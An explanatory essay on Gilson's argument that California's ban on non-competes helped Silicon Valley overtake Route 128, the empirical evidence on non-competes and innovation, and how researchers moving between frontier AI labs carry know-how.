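# Gilson's non-compete thesis and the spread of know-how between frontier AI labs

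## Gilson's argument and how its parts fit together

A non-compete is a promise by an employee not to join or start a competing business for a set time after leaving. Courts in most American states enforce non-competes they find reasonable, but California's courts do not. In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, the legal scholar Ronald Gilson (1999) argued that this difference helps explain why Silicon Valley overtook Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Engineers in California could take what they knew from firm to firm, which he argued benefited the whole region. Some writers on AI now use the same reasoning, mostly without citing Gilson, to explain why the frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models) stay close to one another.

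In 1965 Route 128 had roughly three times as many technology jobs as Silicon Valley. By 1975 the Valley was about 15% ahead, and over the next fifteen years it added three times as many technology jobs as Route 128. These figures are rough. Gilson also reports that employment between 1965 and 1975 grew fivefold in the Valley and "not quite doubled" around Boston, but the Valley comes out ahead only if Route 128 grew by about half. Still, the reversal is clear. In semiconductors and electronic components, Route 128 employed about 27,500 people in 1959 and the Valley 10,000; by 1980 Route 128 employed 19,000 and the Valley 64,000.

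Both districts grew up around strong universities, Harvard and MIT in one case and Stanford in the other, and both relied partly on defence money. The puzzle is why two places with similar beginnings developed differently.

### Clusters, and the knowledge inside them

The economist Alfred Marshall explained in 1890 why firms in one trade settle near each other. Employers attract skilled workers, who attract more employers, and skilled labour becomes cheaper to find as this continues. A benefit that a firm gets from being near similar firms is called an agglomeration economy. The explanation needs an extra step for high technology, because the most important input there is knowledge, which should be easy to get from anywhere. A scientist in any city can read a new result on the day it is published.

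Gilson, following the economic geographers of the 1990s, answers that only some knowledge travels that way. Tacit knowledge, the skill and experience needed to make a technique work, is hard to write down, so it moves with the people who learned it on the job. When an engineer changes employers, the new firm benefits from learning that the old firm paid for. Economists call this a knowledge spillover.

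Gilson argued that spillovers matter most when a district's main product grows old. While a product is new, firms need to be near one another. Once it is standard, production moves to places with cheaper land and labour, as semiconductor assembly moved from the Valley to Asia, and the district declines unless its firms come up with something new. Gilson argued that they are more likely to do so when know-how moves steadily between them. He called this a "second-stage agglomeration economy" and credited it with repeatedly restarting the Valley's product cycle, while Route 128 grew and then declined with the minicomputer. Robert Noyce, a founder of Intel, had made a similar observation in 1982, pointing to "the mobility of our personnel, which quickly diffuses knowledge of new techniques". Gilson infers this effect on new products from the histories of the two districts and does not measure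 it directly.

AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies regional economies, had already made job-hopping central to her account of Silicon Valley in *Regional Advantage* (1994). Staff turnover at the Valley's electronics firms averaged more than 35% a year in the 1970s, and former Hewlett-Packard executives alone founded eighteen start-ups between 1974 and 1984. Engineers on Route 128 expected to spend their careers rising through one large company. Those companies made most of their own parts, so what they learned stayed in-house. Saxenian attributed the contrast to business culture, which she saw as open and new in California but loyal and cautious in New England.

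Rob Valletta of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (FRBSF) pointed out in 2002 that her evidence on mobility was largely anecdotal. But Gilson could also draw on Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut, who found that patent-holding semiconductor engineers in the Valley changed jobs within their region eight times as often as those on Route 128.

Gilson accepted nearly all of this and disagreed only about the cause. One would expect any successful place to have a culture that fits the local way of making money, whichever came first. Something must have started the Valley's habits, and he proposed that it was the law.

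### What the law lets through and what it stops

Trade secret law looks like the obvious obstacle to this movement. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An engineer who leaves may use her general skill and knowledge of the industry, but not her former employer's trade secrets.

Gilson argued that the rule barely slows anyone down in practice. Nobody can say with confidence where an engineer's general skill ends and the employer's secret begins. The employer must also show that it took reasonable precautions, and a company whose staff ignored its strict rules is worse off in court than one that never wrote any. Judges can seldom settle such questions without a full trial, so suits are slow and expensive. The delay helps defendants, according to a litigator Gilson cited, and a suit may itself expose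 the secret to more people.

The law on inventions leaves a similar gap. An idea belongs to the employee until the invention is complete in her mind and some objective evidence corroborates it, so an engineer with a half-formed idea can leave with it before writing it down. Trade secret law is effective against copying documents or outright theft, but much less so against people using knowledge they carry in their heads.

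A non-compete avoids all these difficulties because the employer doesn't have to prove what the employee knows or uses. It bars her from working for rival firms, usually for one or two years. In a fast-moving industry, the know-how is out of date by then, so she has little that a competitor would want beyond her general skills.

Massachusetts judges enforce a non-compete if it lasts no longer and reaches no further than the employer's legitimate interests require. Gilson cites a count of ten preliminary injunction decisions between February 1994 and July 1996, in which courts granted eight of the injunctions. The sample is small and covers only disputes that reached a judge. Still, a preliminary injunction can come early enough to keep someone from starting work, while a trade secret suit is slow. An engineer considering a start-up would take the risk of an injunction seriously.

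Sickles, a manager in New England, left Ferrofluidics, which made seals for chip-making equipment. He moved to California to set up a competing business after lawyers advised him that the state does not generally recognise non-competes. Ferrofluidics still won a three-year injunction against him from a federal court in New Hampshire.

The California rule is section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which voids any contract to the extent that it bars a person from a lawful occupation or business. There are exceptions for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. California courts have also struck down terms that merely penalise competition, such as the loss of a pension, and they have refused to let employers avoid the rule by specifying another state's law in the contract. Gilson looked for a California decision that enforced an employee's non-compete to protect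 trade secrets and found none.

This rule was not designed for engineers. It comes from a draft civil code that David Dudley Field, a New York lawyer who campaigned to replace judge-made law with written codes, published for his own state in 1865. New York never enacted it. California, which had a muddle of Spanish, Mexican and English law to sort out, adopted Field's code in 1872, including the clause that became section 16600. In his comment on the clause, Field complained that judges had allowed restraints of trade to go too far. The two cases he cited concerned steamboats on the Hudson and the sale of a law practice, not employees.

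The accidental origin of California's ban matters to the argument because a rule from 1872 cannot be a result of the electronics boom, as a law passed in the 1960s to help the industry might have been. Some other peculiarity of California might still explain the boom. A ban is also not enough by itself. North Dakota inherited a code modelled on California's and also bans non-competes, but its technology sector is so small that FRBSF left it out of its comparison of leading technology states. This fits Gilson's account, in which the universities come first and the law matters later. That order also explains how Route 128 could get started under Massachusetts law. Many of its founders came from non-profit research laboratories such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which Gilson thought very unlikely to have asked their staff for non-competes.

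### Why the firms could not manage it alone

Gilson argues that firms may not allow free movement without help from the law, even if it is good for their district, because they face a collective action problem. Each firm gains by restricting its own employees' movement, but all of them are worse off when every firm does so.

Suppose a district has ten firms (the numbers in this example are invented, not Gilson's). A firm that lets its staff leave freely loses 3, because rivals learn what it knows, and each of the other nine firms gains 1. A firm that stops its staff from leaving loses nothing and still gains 1 from every other firm that lets its staff leave.

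| Other firms that stay open | Result for a firm that stays open | Result for a firm that restricts |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | −3 | 0 |

If all ten firms stay open, each gains 9 from its neighbours and loses 3, for a net of 6. A firm that restricts alone keeps the full 9. In every row, restricting leaves a firm 3 better off than staying open, so its best choice doesn't depend on what the others do. All ten therefore restrict, and each ends up with 0 instead of the 6 it would have had if all had stayed open.

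A ban on non-competes removes the option to restrict (the right-hand column), so each firm gets its 6 without having to trust its neighbours or understand spillovers. On Gilson's reading, this is roughly what happened. Saxenian had reported that the Valley's early employers took legal action when people left, and came to accept the departures only after those efforts failed.

Firms were still sometimes tempted to sue employees who left. In 1997 the database company Informix sued eleven programmers who had left for its competitor Oracle, and Oracle took out advertisements advising Informix to hire programmers instead of lawyers. By then, a firm that sued departing employees risked its reputation among the people it hoped to hire. Gilson thought that such penalties made the pattern of employees moving between firms self-enforcing, because the culture that grew up around it helped to sustain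 what the law had started.

The argument depends on firms gaining more from an open district than they lose. If the loss in the example is raised from 3 to 10, a fully open district leaves every firm at −1, and the ban would keep them all in the worse outcome. The example also assumes a fixed amount of research, but a firm that expects its rivals to pick up its results may do less, which leaves less to spill over. Gilson agreed that whether the gains exceed the losses is an empirical question. His own evidence was mainly that the Valley had done so much better than Route 128.

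### Ways round the ban, and a rival legal explanation

Even under section 16600, employers had other ways to protect themselves. Participants at a University of Chicago workshop put one of them to Gilson: if employees can leave with valuable know-how, employers can pay them less from the start, much as workers in theory pay for general training through lower wages. Gilson answered that there was no evidence that salaries were systematically lower in the Valley than on Route 128. He suggested that employers had learned from experience that free movement helped them more than it hurt them, and that by the time they had learned this, any single firm that cut pay would have suffered in the labour market.

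This reply is weak. Gilson did not measure the wage gap. And if the Valley's firms were more productive, they would have paid more anyway, so their salaries could have been high even with a discount for know-how.

Employers that valued their own secrets above their neighbours' spillovers could also have moved their research to a state such as Massachusetts. Gilson saw no wave of such departures, and the work that did leave was mostly manufacturing and assembly. The Swiss drug company Novartis had just chosen La Jolla, in southern California, for a $250 million genomics institute whose sole purpose was to create intellectual property. Gilson himself called this evidence "casual empiricism", and Novartis had another reason to choose La Jolla, since the institute would be next door to the Scripps Research Institute, with which the company had a long research agreement. The fact that employers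 stayed shows that California's attractions as a whole outweighed the risk of losing secrets, but not that spillovers were the decisive attraction.

Exit does fit the logic of the ten firms, though, if know-how is tacit. A firm that moved across the country could restrict its staff, but it would be too far away to receive its neighbours' 9, so it would get 0 instead of 6.

Alan Hyde, another legal scholar working on the same question at the same time, agreed with Gilson that the law mattered but disagreed about which law. In *Silicon Valley's High-Velocity Labor Market*, Hyde (1998) argued that neither non-competes nor trade secret agreements can be effectively enforced in California, and that companies that sued departing staff usually lost and then had trouble recruiting. In an unpublished manuscript, the version Gilson answers, he emphasized trade secrets. California courts have remarked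 in passing in several opinions that a non-compete is valid if the employer needs it to protect a trade secret. If so, Hyde reasoned, non-competes add nothing to trade secret law, and the real difference between the two states must be that California protects trade secrets more weakly.

Gilson replied that Hyde had cited no cases to show that California's trade secret protection was weaker. The state's statute suggested that it was stronger. In 1985 California adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that most states use, but left out the words that deny protection to information others could readily find out. Its version therefore protected more information than the model did.

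Hyde suggested the Valley's lawyers as another possible explanation. They assured investors that a start-up was free to use its technology, knowing that the founders' old employer would not risk its reputation by suing. But an employer has reason to fear for its reputation only where people already expect to move freely between jobs, and that expectation is what needs explaining. Massachusetts employers seem to have valued non-competes because trade secret suits worked so badly for them.

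Gilson has the stronger argument here. If trade secret law is about equally weak in both states, it can't explain why they diverged. Hyde's later writing is also closer to Gilson's position than the manuscript was. In *Should Noncompetes Be Enforced*, an article from more than a decade later, Hyde describes non-competes as completely unenforceable in California and says that this "must be part of the mix" behind the state's job-hopping.

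### Gilson's three cautions

Gilson closed with three warnings about the implications of his account. In one, he questioned the usual advice of economists who study law, which is to protect intellectual property fully because people who cannot capture the gains from an invention will invent too little. Silicon Valley's record suggested to him that firms in a district may be worth more, on average, when that protection is slightly incomplete. He did not offer this as a general rule, since it depends on whether the average firm gains more from the district's survival than it loses from weaker protection, and that could differ from place to place.

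His second warning concerned inevitable disclosure, the doctrine that a court may bar someone from a new job because they would inevitably use a former employer's secrets there. In the leading case, *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker Oats for six months, although he had signed no non-compete. The court thought he could not plan Gatorade's marketing without drawing on what he knew of PepsiCo's plans for its own sports drink.

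Gilson saw that such reasoning applies all too easily to tacit knowledge. Much of what an engineer learns is which methods fail, and she can hardly repeat a failed method at a new job just because her former employer paid to discover that it fails. He expected California judges to refuse an employer that had no non-compete. He worried more that an employer with good lawyers might write a non-compete that cited the doctrine as its justification, then rely on those old remarks about trade secrets.

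California's courts later rejected both. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Company* (2002), a lock manufacturer asked a California appeals court to stop its former vice-president of sales from doing the same work for its fiercest competitor. The court found the facts hard to distinguish from PepsiCo's and acknowledged that most courts to consider the doctrine had adopted some form of it, but rejected it because it imposes a non-compete after the fact, without the employee's consent. It added that an employer with a non-compete cannot use the doctrine to support it, which blocks the route that had worried Gilson. The court also repeated the old remark that a non-compete may be valid if it is necessary to protect trade secrets, so that loophole remained in theory. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008), the Supreme Court of California held that section 16600 prohibits employee non-competes unless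 a statutory exception applies, and Hyde understood the decision to leave no other exceptions.

Elsewhere, more courts may accept the doctrine in the future. Many now reject it, reasoning that the employer could have asked for a non-compete. Shoemaker (2025) argues that a federal ban on non-competes would remove that reason and make some judges more sympathetic to it.

Finally, Gilson did not advise states that want their own Silicon Valley to simply copy section 16600. Writing about patents in 1990, Robert Merges and Richard Nelson had distinguished discrete technologies from cumulative ones. A discrete invention, such as the ballpoint pen, can be improved but does not lead to a long series of further advances. In a cumulative technology, such as computing, each advance builds on earlier ones. Merges and Nelson favoured broad patents for discrete inventions, because there is little follow-on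 work to discourage, and narrow patents for cumulative technologies, because most of their value comes from later advances.

Gilson applied the distinction to know-how. He argued that a ban on non-competes suits a district where most technology is cumulative, so California should keep its rule. A state with other industries might do better with the reasonableness test that most states already use, which lets a judge weigh the public interest case by case. A later model by Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job Hopping in Silicon Valley*, supports a similar conclusion. In computing, the gains from job-hopping probably outweigh the lost incentive to invest in knowledge, but in most other settings they probably do not.

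Hyde took the opposite view. He allowed that some industry might need non-competes, but wrote that nobody had ever identified one, and he wanted any industry that claimed the need to prove it. His position has a practical advantage, because Gilson's approach would require a judge to decide, while an industry is still young, whether its inventions are likely to lead to others.

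## Tests of the argument and rival explanations

Gilson and Hyde had little data on what non-competes do when they disagreed about which industries need them. Economists have since collected a good deal, and it bears on three claims in Gilson's argument. The evidence is strong for the first, that non-competes reduce job changes, and fairly good for the second, that fewer job changes mean fewer spillovers and less innovation. The third, that these effects explain Silicon Valley's lead over Route 128, remains unproved.

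### Do non-competes keep people in their jobs?

*Job Hopping in Silicon Valley* uses data from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer found that college-educated men in the Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters in other states. Computer workers elsewhere in California changed employers about as often as those in the Valley, which suggests a statewide cause, such as the law, rather than a culture peculiar to the Valley. But outside computing, Californians changed jobs no more often than workers in other states.

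That result is a problem for Gilson's thesis, because section 16600 applies to every trade. The three economists answered that computers are modular. Many firms make parts that fit together, so skills transfer easily and engineers gain by moving to whichever firm has the best design. Where people have less to gain from moving, a ban on non-competes changes little. This is plausible, but something else peculiar to computing in California could produce the same pattern, and the economists acknowledged having no direct evidence that the law was the cause.

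California and Massachusetts differ in their industries, universities, weather and much else, and comparing just these two regions cannot separate the effects of those differences. Every comparison between places has this problem. A change in one state's law is better evidence. The state's weather and universities are the same just before and just after it, and states that kept their law show roughly what would have happened without the change. The comparison can still mislead if something else affected the state at the same time, or if the law changed because of what local firms were already doing.

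Marx and Fleming's *Non-compete Agreements* reports that Michigan had a ban on non-competes much like California's until 1985, when the legislature reformed the state's antitrust law and repealed the ban along with several older statutes. Nobody seems to have intended the repeal. An employment lawyer of the time recalled, "We backed our way into it," and the legislative analysis, which runs to dozens of pages, never mentions non-competes.

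Marx, Fleming and Debbie Strumsky compared inventors who had filed patents in Michigan before the change with inventors in ten states they classed as not enforcing non-competes. Mobility rose from 7.18% to 8.98% in Michigan and from 7.95% to 10.80% in the other states, so Michigan's rise was about 1 percentage point smaller. After controlling for other factors, including the car industry's troubles, they estimated that the new law cut mobility by 8.1% relative to the other states. The effect was larger for inventors with highly specialised skills, who would have had the most trouble finding work outside their field.

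The legal scholars Jonathan Barnett and Ted Sichelman, who published a defence of non-competes in 2020, think this result is unreliable. They point out that the repeal did not revive non-competes signed before 1985. Employers had to ask their staff to sign again, so the effect should have grown slowly. Instead, it was strong for several years and then weakened.

One possible reply is that people obey non-competes even when no court would enforce them. Marx interviewed 52 patent holders in speech recognition and found that a quarter of those who signed a non-compete and then changed jobs left the industry. No employer had sued any of them. This could explain an early effect in Michigan, but not why the effect faded.

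Barnett and Sichelman also argue that most of the ten comparison states did enforce reasonable non-competes. This weakens the mobility estimate less than it weakens a related finding, that inventors left Michigan for states that did not enforce non-competes. The mobility estimate depends on the comparison states' law having stayed the same, not on its having been lenient. By Barnett and Sichelman's count, the finding about inventors leaving Michigan rests on only 20 to 25 extra moves a year.

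Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr avoid these problems with an experiment in *Clause and Effect*. They worked with two finance firms that made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters, and randomly assigned which offers included a non-compete. Removing the non-compete raised movement between the competing firms by 36–52%. Local culture can't explain the difference, because the assignment was random. But freelance recruiters on short contracts are very different from chip designers, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

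*The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility* (Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz, 2025) found effects in the same direction across the wider American workforce, with the largest among the workers most likely to sign non-competes. The claim about job changes is therefore well supported, even without the evidence from Michigan.

### Does less movement mean less innovation?

Reinmuth and Rockall (2024), in *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, applied the Michigan method to many states. They used an index that scores each state's law on seven questions, such as which business interests a non-compete may protect. They studied 26 changes in enforceability between 1991 and 2016. Most of these changes came from court rulings, and most made non-competes easier to enforce. After an average-sized increase in enforceability, corporate patenting in the state fell by 13%, and they expected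 inventor mobility to fall by 22%.

Ohio shows the pattern in a single state. In March 2004, its supreme court suddenly made non-competes enforceable in more circumstances. Patenting then fell relative to a "synthetic" Ohio, a weighted mix of other states used to estimate what would have happened without the ruling. Inventors also moved between employers within the state less often.

Reinmuth and Rockall have since revised their estimates and broken them down further:

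| Measure | Change after a typical increase in enforceability |
|---|---|
| Corporate patents | −14% |
| Patents in older fields | −13% |
| Patents in young fields | −32% |
| Patents of venture-backed firms | −23% |
| Share of inventors changing employers | −31% |
| The same share at venture-backed firms | −64% |
| Productivity of listed firms | −6% |

The large fall in young fields, which include much of software, roughly fits Gilson's view that a ban on non-competes suits technologies in which each advance builds on the last.

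Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, studied changes in noncompete law from 1991 to 2014. They weighted each patent by how often later patents cited it and found, in their December 2024 revision, that an average increase in enforceability reduced a state's total by 16–18%. The effect grew over time and lasted at least ten years.

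They also checked whether the missing inventions had appeared in other states instead. Technologies whose inventors were concentrated in states that tightened their law lost patents nationally, which should not have happened if the inventions had only moved. The estimates imply that an average tightening in every state would cut patenting in a typical technology by 23%.

The two teams' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were separate, since both use patent records and legal changes from much the same years. Johnson and colleagues also find that stricter enforceability reduces business formation, while Reinmuth and Rockall find little effect. Neither team observed a change as large as the gap between California and Massachusetts. The average change in Reinmuth and Rockall's 2024 sample was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinmuth and Rockall limit their conclusion to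 current levels of enforceability in the United States, and allow that non-competes might help at other levels.

Patents are also an imperfect measure because they vary enormously in value, many inventions are never patented, and patents leave out tacit knowledge, which matters most in Gilson's account. Worse, non-competes could change what firms patent without changing what they invent. If staff cannot leave for a rival, secrets are safer and a firm has less need of a patent. Kang and Lee, cited by Johnson and colleagues, found that California firms traded off patents against secrecy after non-competes became less enforceable there.

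Both teams looked for signs that a shift to secrecy explained their results. Drug and medical device firms patent almost everything, because rivals can take their products apart, yet their patenting also fell. Johnson and colleagues found no detectable change in firms' reported use of valuable trade secrets. Manufacturing processes are easier to hide than products, so a shift to secrecy should have reduced process patents most, but Reinmuth and Rockall found no such pattern. Productivity also fell, and that measure does not depend on patents. Secrecy might account for part of the decline in patenting, but probably not most of it.

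### Would firms invest less without non-competes?

Barnett and Sichelman's main theoretical objection concerns investment and starts from the economist Gary Becker's distinction between skills useful at only one firm and skills useful elsewhere. An employer that teaches an engineer widely useful skills may lose the benefit if she leaves. She could promise to stay, but the employer has no reason to believe her, and few people could afford to pay for the training in advance.

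A non-compete makes the employee's promise credible, because a rival that wants to hire her must first pay for her release. Nortel, for example, paid Motorola $11 million to release Motorola's chief operating officer from a non-compete. Without non-competes, Barnett and Sichelman argue, firms may teach their staff less, split projects between teams that know little of one another's work, or do less research.

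There is evidence that non-competes encourage firms to invest in knowledge and skills. Johnson and colleagues found that listed firms invested more in intangible assets, which include research, when non-competes became easier to enforce. *Noncompete Agreements and Bargaining Power* (Gopal, Li and Rawling, 2026) sets out a model in which non-competes encourage firms to teach skills useful across an industry, if the firms have most of the bargaining power. In the paper's data, the wage gains associated with non-competes go mainly to workers who do not negotiate, which fits the model.

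Other results are less favourable. Jeffers found that stricter enforceability raised physical investment but not intangible investment, the reverse of what Johnson and colleagues found. Marx and Fleming report that Garmaise found lower research spending among listed firms where non-competes were enforceable, perhaps because employees had less reason to improve their skills.

More importantly, patenting fell even within the listed firms that Johnson and colleagues studied, although those firms were investing more. Barnett and Sichelman are right that non-competes can encourage investment, but on this evidence the extra spending did not make up for what the firms lost. Firms may also be able to protect themselves with milder contract terms. Every contract in the recruiter experiment included a non-disclosure agreement, and Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that removing the non-compete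 led to leaks of secrets. In *The Economics of Noncompete Clauses*, a 2026 review, Starr concludes that less restrictive terms often appear to be enough.

### Is the lost innovation due to lost spillovers?

Gilson argued that non-competes hurt innovation by stopping know-how from spreading, but they could also hurt it by leaving people stuck in the wrong jobs. A fall in innovation is therefore not enough to confirm his argument. Mueller (2022) found that inventors became 30% less productive when non-competes pushed them into another industry, while those who changed industry without that pressure became 16% more productive.

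*Worker Heterogeneity and the Effect of Non-Competes on Firm Performance* (He and Wintoki, 2026) looks at states that made non-competes harder to enforce. Return on assets rose by 1.4 percentage points at firms in industries that depend heavily on knowledge workers, relative to other firms in the same state. The gains went mostly to the firms that were already the most productive. The more productive inventors also moved towards these firms, and the gap between them and other firms widened.

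Free movement of employees should help trailing AI labs catch up if people carry know-how to competitors, but it should help the leaders pull away if the best people gather at the best firms. Both can happen at once, and the law alone doesn't determine which effect is larger. This complicates the use of Gilson's argument to explain why the labs' capabilities stay close.

Patent citations give the best evidence for spillovers specifically. Reinmuth and Rockall found that firms cited their own earlier patents more and other firms' patents less after non-competes became more enforceable. Johnson and colleagues found that enforceability had twice as large an effect on patents that drew on other American firms' work as on patents that did not. Poor matching of workers to jobs would not obviously produce that pattern. But citations record only knowledge that is already written down, so they are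 indirect evidence of what happens to tacit knowledge.

### Does the law explain Silicon Valley's lead?

Even if non-competes reduce innovation in general, California's refusal to enforce them may have had little to do with the Valley's rise. Barnett and Sichelman argue that the law in California and Massachusetts differed less than Gilson thought. In 1987 a federal appeals court allowed non-competes in California that closed off only a narrow part of a profession, and the state's supreme court did not reject that exception until 2008. Federal rulings in the 1980s let employers make some deferred pay conditional on not competing. California employers also kept writing non-competes anyway. In a recent survey, 19% of the state's workers had one, about the same share as in states that enforce them.

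The timing weakens the point about exceptions. Barnett and Sichelman say the Valley overtook Route 128 in the 1980s, but by Gilson's figures the Valley already had more technology jobs in 1975. The survey is a better argument, because if workers obey clauses without checking whether they are valid, the ban freed fewer people than its wording suggests.

California firms also had substitutes for non-competes. They could sue over patents or trade secrets, claim ownership of inventions that an employee made shortly after leaving, or pay staff in shares that they would forfeit if they left early. Google sued Uber in 2017 after Uber bought the start-up of Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had left Google's self-driving car project. The judge barred Levandowski from working on the disputed technology, and Uber eventually fired him. Barnett and Sichelman observe that a non-compete would have had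 much the same effect.

But employers in other states have most of these tools too, and stronger non-competes still reduced job changes there, so the tools cannot fully replace non-competes. Some Silicon Valley firms also seem to have found the tools inadequate. From 2005, Apple, Google and others reportedly agreed not to hire one another's staff, and they later settled with the Department of Justice over alleged antitrust violations.

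Barnett and Sichelman's evidence from Massachusetts is harder to answer. Engineers left Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), the leading minicomputer maker on Route 128, to found Data General in 1968, and engineers from Honeywell founded Prime in 1972. In a study of 22 Massachusetts computer firms between 1965 and 1975, half of the products came directly from technology people brought from previous employers, and another quarter came indirectly. Accounts from the early 1980s describe firms bidding for each other's engineers and don't mention non-competes as an obstacle.

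Almeida and Kogut's figures on job changes support the opposite conclusion, but they cover only semiconductors, where the Valley had more employers to move between. Know-how clearly did spread between firms along Route 128, but Barnett and Sichelman concede that it is unknown how often employers there used or enforced non-competes.

They also doubt that Massachusetts declined for long. One index of science and technology ranked it the top state in every edition from 2002 to 2018. In 2015, New England's biotech firms raised about $10.6 billion from outside investors, against $6.5 billion for Bay Area biotech firms. A state that enforces non-competes can evidently support a leading cluster. Gilson could accept this, since he thought a reasonableness test for non-competes might suit industries unlike Silicon Valley's, and drug firms differ in relying heavily on patents.

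Martin Kenney and Urs von Burg proposed in 1999 that Silicon Valley and Route 128 diverged because the Valley made semiconductors and Route 128 made minicomputers. A chip could go into almost any machine, so each improvement opened markets for new firms. Minicomputers served mainly technical and industrial customers, who left for cheaper workstations and personal computers. On this account, engineers may have changed jobs often because the Valley's growth kept creating new firms, and the law merely did not stop them.

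This explains the collapse of the minicomputer firms better than Gilson does. It doesn't explain as well why the Valley came to lead in semiconductors, since Route 128 started well ahead in that industry. Historians usually trace the Valley's industry to the luck of Shockley Transistors setting up there and to the engineers who left it in 1957 to found Fairchild Semiconductor. Non-competes are meant to prevent such departures, though nobody can know whether one would have stopped these engineers. The technology had many uses, which gave engineers opportunities elsewhere, and California law made it easier for them to leave. The law probably helped the Valley, but nobody has shown that Route 128 would have kept its lead under the same rule.

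## How moving researchers carry know-how between AI labs

In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI at the frontier. Shockley's engineers had left to found Fairchild in much the same way. Some writers on AI think this kind of movement is why no lab has pulled far ahead. The computer scientist François Fleuret argued in June 2026 that high turnover kept information flowing between labs and had prevented a single provider from dominating.

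Others credit California's law. In *OpenAI Strikes Back*, the commentator daveshap argues that no lab can hoard what it learns, because researchers in California can leave at any time and take tacit knowledge with them. The essay compares these researchers to medieval journeymen, who learned each master's methods by moving between workshops. It also retells the Route 128 story, crediting "scholars" without naming Gilson. *California’s Ban on Non-Competes Is Reshaping Competition Through Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Procopio, likewise holds that free movement has mattered particularly in AI, where experienced people are scarce.

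Academic work that explicitly applies Gilson's thesis to AI labs is hard to find. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes his mechanism without the Silicon Valley history. It argues that non-disclosure agreements and trade secret law may protect specific information, but they do not stop expertise and methods from spreading as researchers change jobs.

The AI version of the thesis also goes further than Gilson's. He argued that firms in a district where employees can move freely between them do better as a group, not that they end up level. Know-how that flows from weaker firms to the strongest one is still a spillover, and it widens the gap. The claim that researchers' movement between labs keeps the labs close therefore needs its own evidence.

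### What a researcher can take without taking a file

Developers train a frontier model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text using a very large collection of documents. Post-training then trains it to follow instructions, write code or work through a problem step by step. Both stages involve many choices, and published papers explain only some of them.

Much of the know-how concerns scale. Full-sized training runs are too expensive to repeat, so researchers test ideas on small models first. Some ideas that help a small model do nothing for one a hundred times larger, or make it worse. Someone who has watched the large runs knows which results from small models to trust.

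Experience also helps when a training run goes wrong. The model's error may stop falling or jump, and the cause could be a faulty chip, a bad batch of data, a rounding problem or a poorly chosen setting. Someone who has seen the same pattern before knows which cause to check first, while a newcomer has to test them one at a time as thousands of chips sit idle or do useless work.

Researchers also carry knowledge of dead ends, as Gilson described. A researcher who saw her lab waste three months on a method won't suggest it at her next job, and no court could sensibly order her to try it.

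Reuters (2025) listed what some of Meta's recruits had done for its rivals, and several had been close to these decisions. Jack Rae had been a technical lead for pre-training Gemini, Google's main model, and had led the work on reasoning in Gemini 2.5. Hongyu Ren had helped lead post-training for OpenAI's most advanced reasoning models.

Researchers cannot memorise everything else a lab owns and take it with them. A frontier model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are far too many to remember. The training data and most of the code are also files that someone would have to copy, and trade secret law handles that kind of taking best. Researchers cannot take the lab's computing power either, and someone who knows how to train a frontier model can do little with that knowledge at a company without the chips. Researchers who change jobs can therefore even out the methods of labs that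 already have plenty of computing power, but they help a lab with little of it much less.

Some know-how is also divided among the members of a team. One person may understand the data and another the hardware, and neither could reproduce the team's work alone. That may be one reason labs so often hire colleagues together.

### Who has moved

Meta's recruiting in June 2025 is the best-known case. It reportedly first hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai from OpenAI's Zurich office (Malay Mail, 2025). Within days it had signed four more OpenAI researchers, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren (Fortune, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg then sent staff a memo naming eleven recruits from OpenAI and other companies (Paoli, 2025). In July he made Zhao chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence group (Wagner, 2025).

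Researchers have moved both into and out of Thinking Machines Lab. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started it after leaving in 2024 and hired about 20 people from OpenAI before announcing the company. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, went to Meta in late 2025. Early in 2026, two other co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI along with the researcher Sam Schoenholz. Zoph had left OpenAI again by June. Metz joined Meta in August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). In about two years, he had worked at three competing labs, including OpenAI twice. A fourth co-founder, Lilian Weng, also left Thinking Machines in the summer of 2026, reportedly for OpenAI.

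Google's losses that summer drew the most attention. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, announced on 18 June that he was going to OpenAI. A day later, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, announced that he was going to Anthropic. The Chinese report *三天内连失两位传奇* (钛媒体, 2026) gives these dates and adds that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic's pre-training team in May. Kahn (2026) notes in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* that Google had paid a reported $2.7 billion in 2024 for a licensing deal that brought Shazeer back from his own start-up. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him.

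Broader figures also show plenty of movement, which matters because famous researchers may not be typical. The data firm Zeki used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026).

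Researchers' moves between labs are very uneven, though. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports figures from the investment firm SignalFire showing that moves from OpenAI to Anthropic outnumbered moves the other way by eight to one, and moves from DeepMind by almost eleven to one. If know-how travels with people, Anthropic has learned much more from its rivals this way than they have from it.

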